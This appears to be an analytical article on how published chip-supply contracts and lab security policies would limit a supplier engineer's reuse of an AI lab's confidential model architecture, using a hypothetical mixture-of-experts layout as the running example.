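### Which contracts are public

The companies in the best-known chip partnerships have published very little about their confidentiality terms. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the registration statement it filed on October 26, 2026. Rijo lists a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no contract for joint chip development. Anthropic blacked out hardware prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, and the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's funding. US companies don't have to file every commercial contract, so Anthropic may well have a development agreement with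 Amazon that it hasn't published.

In December 2025, Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, signed a contract to supply OpenAI. *Risk Factors*, a section of Cerebras' 2026 prospectus, describes some of the contract's terms. BamSEC's *Cerebras Systems Inc*, a list of the company's filed contracts, includes several redacted agreements but doesn't label any as the one with OpenAI.

Two other contracts show more of the relevant wording. Cerebras' *Master Services Agreement* (2023) sets terms for services to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* covers computing that OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, a cloud company that runs Nvidia GPUs. Neither is a chip design contract, which could differ a lot, especially on who owns inventions. But most of their confidentiality terms are fairly standard, so they are a reasonable guide to what a chip engineer may do.

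### What an engineer may do with an expert layout

Suppose an engineer at a chip supplier learns how a lab will arrange the experts in its next model. Each token will use 16 of 1,024 small experts, and those 16 will always be on four or fewer chips, so the network has to send each token to at most four chips instead of up to 16. The engineer can use this information to design the lab's chip, but the contract determines whether they can use it for anything else.

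The first limit is that Cerebras may use G42's confidential information only as far as its work for G42 requires. It needs written consent to use G42's materials for anyone else's benefit, and G42 can refuse for any reason. Under these terms, the engineer could size the lab's network for four destinations per token, but couldn't reuse that figure for another customer or give it to colleagues training the supplier's own model.

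A chip contract might define the purpose more broadly, such as developing future generations of the supplier's chips. The engineer could then use the layout to improve a chip that the supplier also sells to the lab's rivals. Amazon says that Anthropic's feedback improves Trainium for other customers, so their agreement presumably allows some use of this kind.

The engineer might also work out the layout without being told. In the OpenAI contract, confidential information includes what a company learns by inspection or observation. CoreWeave may not reverse engineer OpenAI's programs or try to derive their algorithms. It may record data such as error rates and capacity use, but not in enough detail to reveal OpenAI's confidential information. An engineer who inferred the 1,024 experts from network traffic would therefore have no more right to use the number than one who read it in an email.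 The ban on reverse engineering has an exception for development work that both companies agreed to, and part of that passage is redacted.

### Who owns the inventions

Companies that work together usually keep what they already owned. Under the contract between Cerebras and G42, each company also keeps what it creates independently during the work. G42 owns the new inventions that Cerebras makes specifically for it, but Cerebras keeps improvements to its own earlier technology.

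Suppose the engineer invents a faster circuit for sending tokens to experts. If it counts as new work for the lab, the lab owns it, and the supplier needs permission to put it in a rival's chip. The supplier can sell it to any customer if it counts as an improvement to the supplier's existing network. This would matter a lot to Broadcom, which reuses circuits across its customers' chips. A rival who saw the circuit might guess that another customer was planning a model with many experts, even if the circuit contained none of the lab's numbers.

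Outsiders can't tell how OpenAI and CoreWeave divide the technology they develop together, because the opening of their ownership clause is blacked out.

### Feedback

Suppliers want to use their customers' suggestions without tracing where each one came from. Cerebras may freely build G42's suggestions and other feedback into its products, as long as it leaves out G42's own information and licensed materials.

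If the lab asks for faster links within groups of four chips, the supplier could treat this as a suggestion and build the links for every customer. If the lab explains that its next model sends each token to at most four chips, the exclusion should apply. But engineers often give the request and the reason in the same sentence. Amazon says its engineers and Anthropic's talk almost daily, and nobody is likely to classify every remark correctly. A lab can reduce the problem by agreeing with the supplier in advance that facts about its models never count as feedback, whoever mentions them.

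### What engineers remember

Some confidentiality agreements have a residuals clause, which lets employees use whatever they remember without notes. The published confidentiality terms for G42 and CoreWeave don't include one, but Microsoft's standard non-disclosure agreement does. Under Microsoft's version, neither company has to restrict the work of employees who have seen the other's secrets. Neither is liable if its employees use what they remember in its products, so each agrees to limit what it discloses.

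Under a residuals clause, a supplier's engineer could leave a meeting about the lab's model and start designing a rival's network for 1,024 experts. The engineer couldn't take the lab's documents, but the layout is short enough to remember. Suppliers have a fair reason to ask for these clauses, since their engineers can't forget what they know and an unhappy customer could otherwise challenge every later project. But for a lab with a valuable new architecture, a residuals clause removes most of the protection the rest of the contract provides.

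Even without one, the engineer could use the layout if it became public. If DeepSeek published a model with the same arrangement, for example, the lab could no longer stop the supplier from using it. The supplier could also use a layout it had developed independently. Cerebras would have to show this from written or other records, so a supplier has good reason to date and keep its design notes.

### Duration, return and audit

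Under the G42 contract, the duty of secrecy has no end date. Many confidentiality agreements last only a few years. That can be too short, even for an architecture that rivals could rediscover in months, because a chip takes about three years to go from idea to production. If a lab shared its layout at the start and the duty ended after three years, the engineer could use the layout elsewhere just as the lab's own chip arrived. A lab would be better protected if the term started when the model was released.

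When the contract ends, Cerebras and G42 must return each other's confidential documents, erase the information from their computers as far as possible and, if asked, certify that they have done so. The engineer would have to delete the spreadsheet containing the expert layout, but the supplier would probably still have its own simulation results and a network design sized for that layout. A skilled colleague could learn something from both.

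G42's audit rights would help little in finding misuse. Audits cover the supplier's records, premises and staff, but only to satisfy G42's customers or a regulator, and part of the list of who may audit is redacted. The auditors also aren't supposed to see records about Cerebras' other customers. A lab that suspected the engineer of reusing its layout in a rival's chip would need to examine the rival's project, which these terms would prevent. The restriction is reasonable, because the rival needs the same protection. A neutral expert could examine both projects and report only whether they overlapped, but the G42 contract doesn't provide for one.

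### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's chip work

Microsoft has much broader rights because it holds a license to OpenAI's technology. In their October 2025 announcement, the companies separated OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, from its other intellectual property. Microsoft's rights to that research last through 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first.

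That end date doesn't apply to Microsoft's rights to model architecture, weights and inference code, or to anything related to data-center hardware and software. Its rights to models and products run through 2032, so it may have access to OpenAI's architectures for longer than to the methods behind them. The license's exclusion of consumer hardware doesn't cover Jalapeño, which is a data-center chip.

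In a November 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella explained how he planned to use these rights. He said Microsoft has access to OpenAI's system-level innovations, including its chip work. Microsoft would first build what OpenAI had designed for OpenAI's own use, then extend it for Microsoft's purposes. He also said Microsoft had given OpenAI some intellectual property to help it get started.

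A Microsoft engineer who learned OpenAI's expert layout could therefore probably use it to design the next version of Microsoft's Maia chip. A Broadcom engineer who learned the same layout while working on Jalapeño would need OpenAI's permission to reuse it, unless Broadcom's contract with OpenAI is unusually generous.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same technology to others. The public summary of the changes includes no withdrawal of Microsoft's access to architecture or data-center hardware.

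Microsoft may also become one of the chip's largest users. Broadcom reportedly wanted Microsoft to guarantee that it would buy 40% of the chips in the first phase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*. Microsoft's engineers would then learn how Jalapeño behaves in use as well as how OpenAI designed it.

### Rules about staff

Checking who worked on a project is easier than checking whose idea somebody used. The published contracts include several rules about who may work on a project, but none was written for the design of a lab's chip.

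| Rule | Published example | Known to apply to a lab's chip project? |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who need the information receive it | G42's contract and OpenAI's with CoreWeave | No, though almost certainly standard |
| The customer approves changes of key staff | G42's contract | No |
| Only named people may enter the site | G42's data centers | No |
| Separate teams serve rival customers | A 2017 order concerning Broadcom and Cisco | No, but common in the chip industry |
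| Visitors read sensitive files under supervision | None in these contracts | No, but common in the chip industry |
| Engineers wait before joining a rival's project | None in these contracts | No, and probably less common |

Under the G42 contract, Cerebras can share confidential information only with staff who work directly on the services and need it. Those staff must be under a written duty of confidence, and G42 can ask for copies of any new undertakings they sign. Cerebras also needs G42's approval to replace key staff. This keeps experienced people on the project but doesn't restrict what they do afterwards, so under these terms an engineer could go straight from one lab's chip to a rival's.

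Cerebras' *Statement of Work* (2024) covers the operation of computers built from its chips for G42. The data center's owner must approve each Cerebras employee who needs to enter. Employees must show photo identification and can stay only as long as necessary, but the listed conditions don't include an escort. G42 can remove confidential information from the logs it sends to prove an outage, which is useful for any lab that has to report faults to a chip vendor.

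Supervised access works best for large files such as traces, which an engineer could read on a locked computer at the lab but not copy. It does little to protect a short fact like the four-chip limit.

#### Separate teams for rivals

Separate teams matter most at Broadcom because, as Tom's Hardware notes, it does the implementation work for two of the three largest US frontier model developers. No public evidence shows how Broadcom separates their projects, although a regulator once required it to separate two others.

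In 2017 Broadcom wanted to buy Brocade, which competed with Cisco in switches for storage networks. Broadcom supplied chips to both, and the FTC was concerned that it would use Cisco's confidential plans to help Brocade. The FTC allowed the purchase on condition that Broadcom give the group serving Cisco separate facilities and a separate computer system, and use Cisco's information only for Cisco's chips. Broadcom is therefore familiar with strict separation, and OpenAI and Google have very likely asked for something similar.

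Even so, the separation is unlikely to be complete. Broadcom supplies high-speed links, power management and packaging for Google's TPUs. A company normally has a limited number of specialists in each of these areas, so some of Broadcom's may work for several customers.

#### Keeping the supplier away from rivals

A lab can protect itself better by restricting which customers its supplier serves. Cerebras' contract with OpenAI prevents it from supporting, collaborating with or selling certain products to named competitors, according to *Risk Factors*. An engineer who learned OpenAI's expert layout would then have fewer rival projects to use it on. By contrast, G42's contract expressly leaves Cerebras free to serve anyone.

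Cerebras warns investors that such a restriction could make it lose business with major AI companies and find it harder to diversify. The restriction also seems to have gaps, since Cerebras agreed in March 2026 to supply AWS, whose parent company builds competing models. Broadcom could hardly accept a broad version of this restriction while working for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Rules about assignments cannot stop an engineer from resigning, and California law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable. Rijo reports that Anthropic employees lose a special class of voting stock if they go to work for a rival. This is a mild deterrent, since Anthropic says the stock has no economic rights and carries votes only on limited matters.

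### Security policies protect weights first

Labs' published security policies focus on protecting model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls in its new ASL-3 protections, including requiring a second person to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also bases its security levels on the risk of weight theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, but doesn't require the same for architecture.

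Independent guidance has also mostly focused on protecting model weights. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND defined five levels of protection for them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). This focus makes sense if the aim is to stop dangerous misuse, because a thief with the weights can run the model almost immediately, while one with only the architecture still has to train it.

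Some defenses for a model's weights don't work for its architecture. If a lab limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a trillion 8-bit weights. The main dimensions of DeepSeek-V3 fit in about 40 bytes, so the same limit wouldn't noticeably slow their theft. An engineer could also pass them on in conversation.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that labs should treat the theft of algorithmic secrets as the more urgent problem. He worried mainly about methods that would help another country train its own advanced models. His argument applies much more to a new form of attention that works at full scale than to a list of layer sizes.

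Labs may protect their methods more strictly than their public policies suggest. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited discussion of its o1 reasoning model to staff working on it. This is a sensible way to protect information that people can remember, and a lab could apply the same limit to a partner's chip engineers. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a policy promising to give architecture the same protection as weights.

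### Whether a lab could prove misuse

The weakness of all these contracts is that a lab may never learn that someone has used its information. Suppose the engineer moves to a rival's project and suggests a network that sends each token to only a few chips. The engineer could honestly point to DeepSeek, which has already published a model that limits how many groups of GPUs each token can reach, and might not remember which idea came from the lab. The rival's chip would appear two or three years later, and its specification would be poor evidence of where any one idea came from.

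If the lab found evidence of misuse, it could have strong legal remedies. The cap on damages between OpenAI and CoreWeave doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality, and OpenAI could also claim lost revenue. G42 could ask a court to stop Cerebras from using its secrets, and G42 wouldn't first have to prove a specific loss. But these remedies deter misuse only if the lab is likely to discover it. If a breach would cost the supplier $1 billion and the lab had a 1% chance of proving it, the expected cost would be $10 million.

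The prospect of another contract gives suppliers a better reason to behave well. A lab can stop sharing plans with a supplier, or choose another for its next chip, without proving anything in court. Analysts at Mizuho, a Japanese bank, estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion in AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, Tom's Hardware reported. Broadcom has also taken on some of the financial risk of chips it supplies to Anthropic. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), Broadcom will support the chips' residual value for an amount equal to the most senior part of the financing.

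Cerebras depends even more on a few customers. It had $510 million of revenue in 2025 and has borrowed $1 billion from OpenAI. If their contract ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the outstanding balance at once. Cerebras therefore has a strong reason not to risk the relationship for a rival's chip project.

But labs depend on their suppliers too. Anthropic is committed to paying Amazon until 2036, so it can't easily leave if it becomes suspicious. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports that Anthropic said in its IPO filing that Broadcom's loan creates potential conflicts of interest. A lab that needs a supplier's chips and credit could easily decide to overlook a suspicion it can't prove.

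The argument about trust also applies better to companies than to individual engineers. Broadcom's managers have strong reasons not to give OpenAI's plans to Google, and even Amazon, which has a competing model, would risk losing a huge customer if it misused what it learned. But these incentives don't stop an engineer from reusing a good idea without realizing it.

For that reason, a lab with an unusual architecture should probably put more effort into negotiating staffing rules than into negotiating larger penalties. It can ask for a list of the engineers who know its expert layout and require the supplier to keep them off rivals' network designs until the model is released. An auditor could check compliance from assignment records without seeing either customer's chip.
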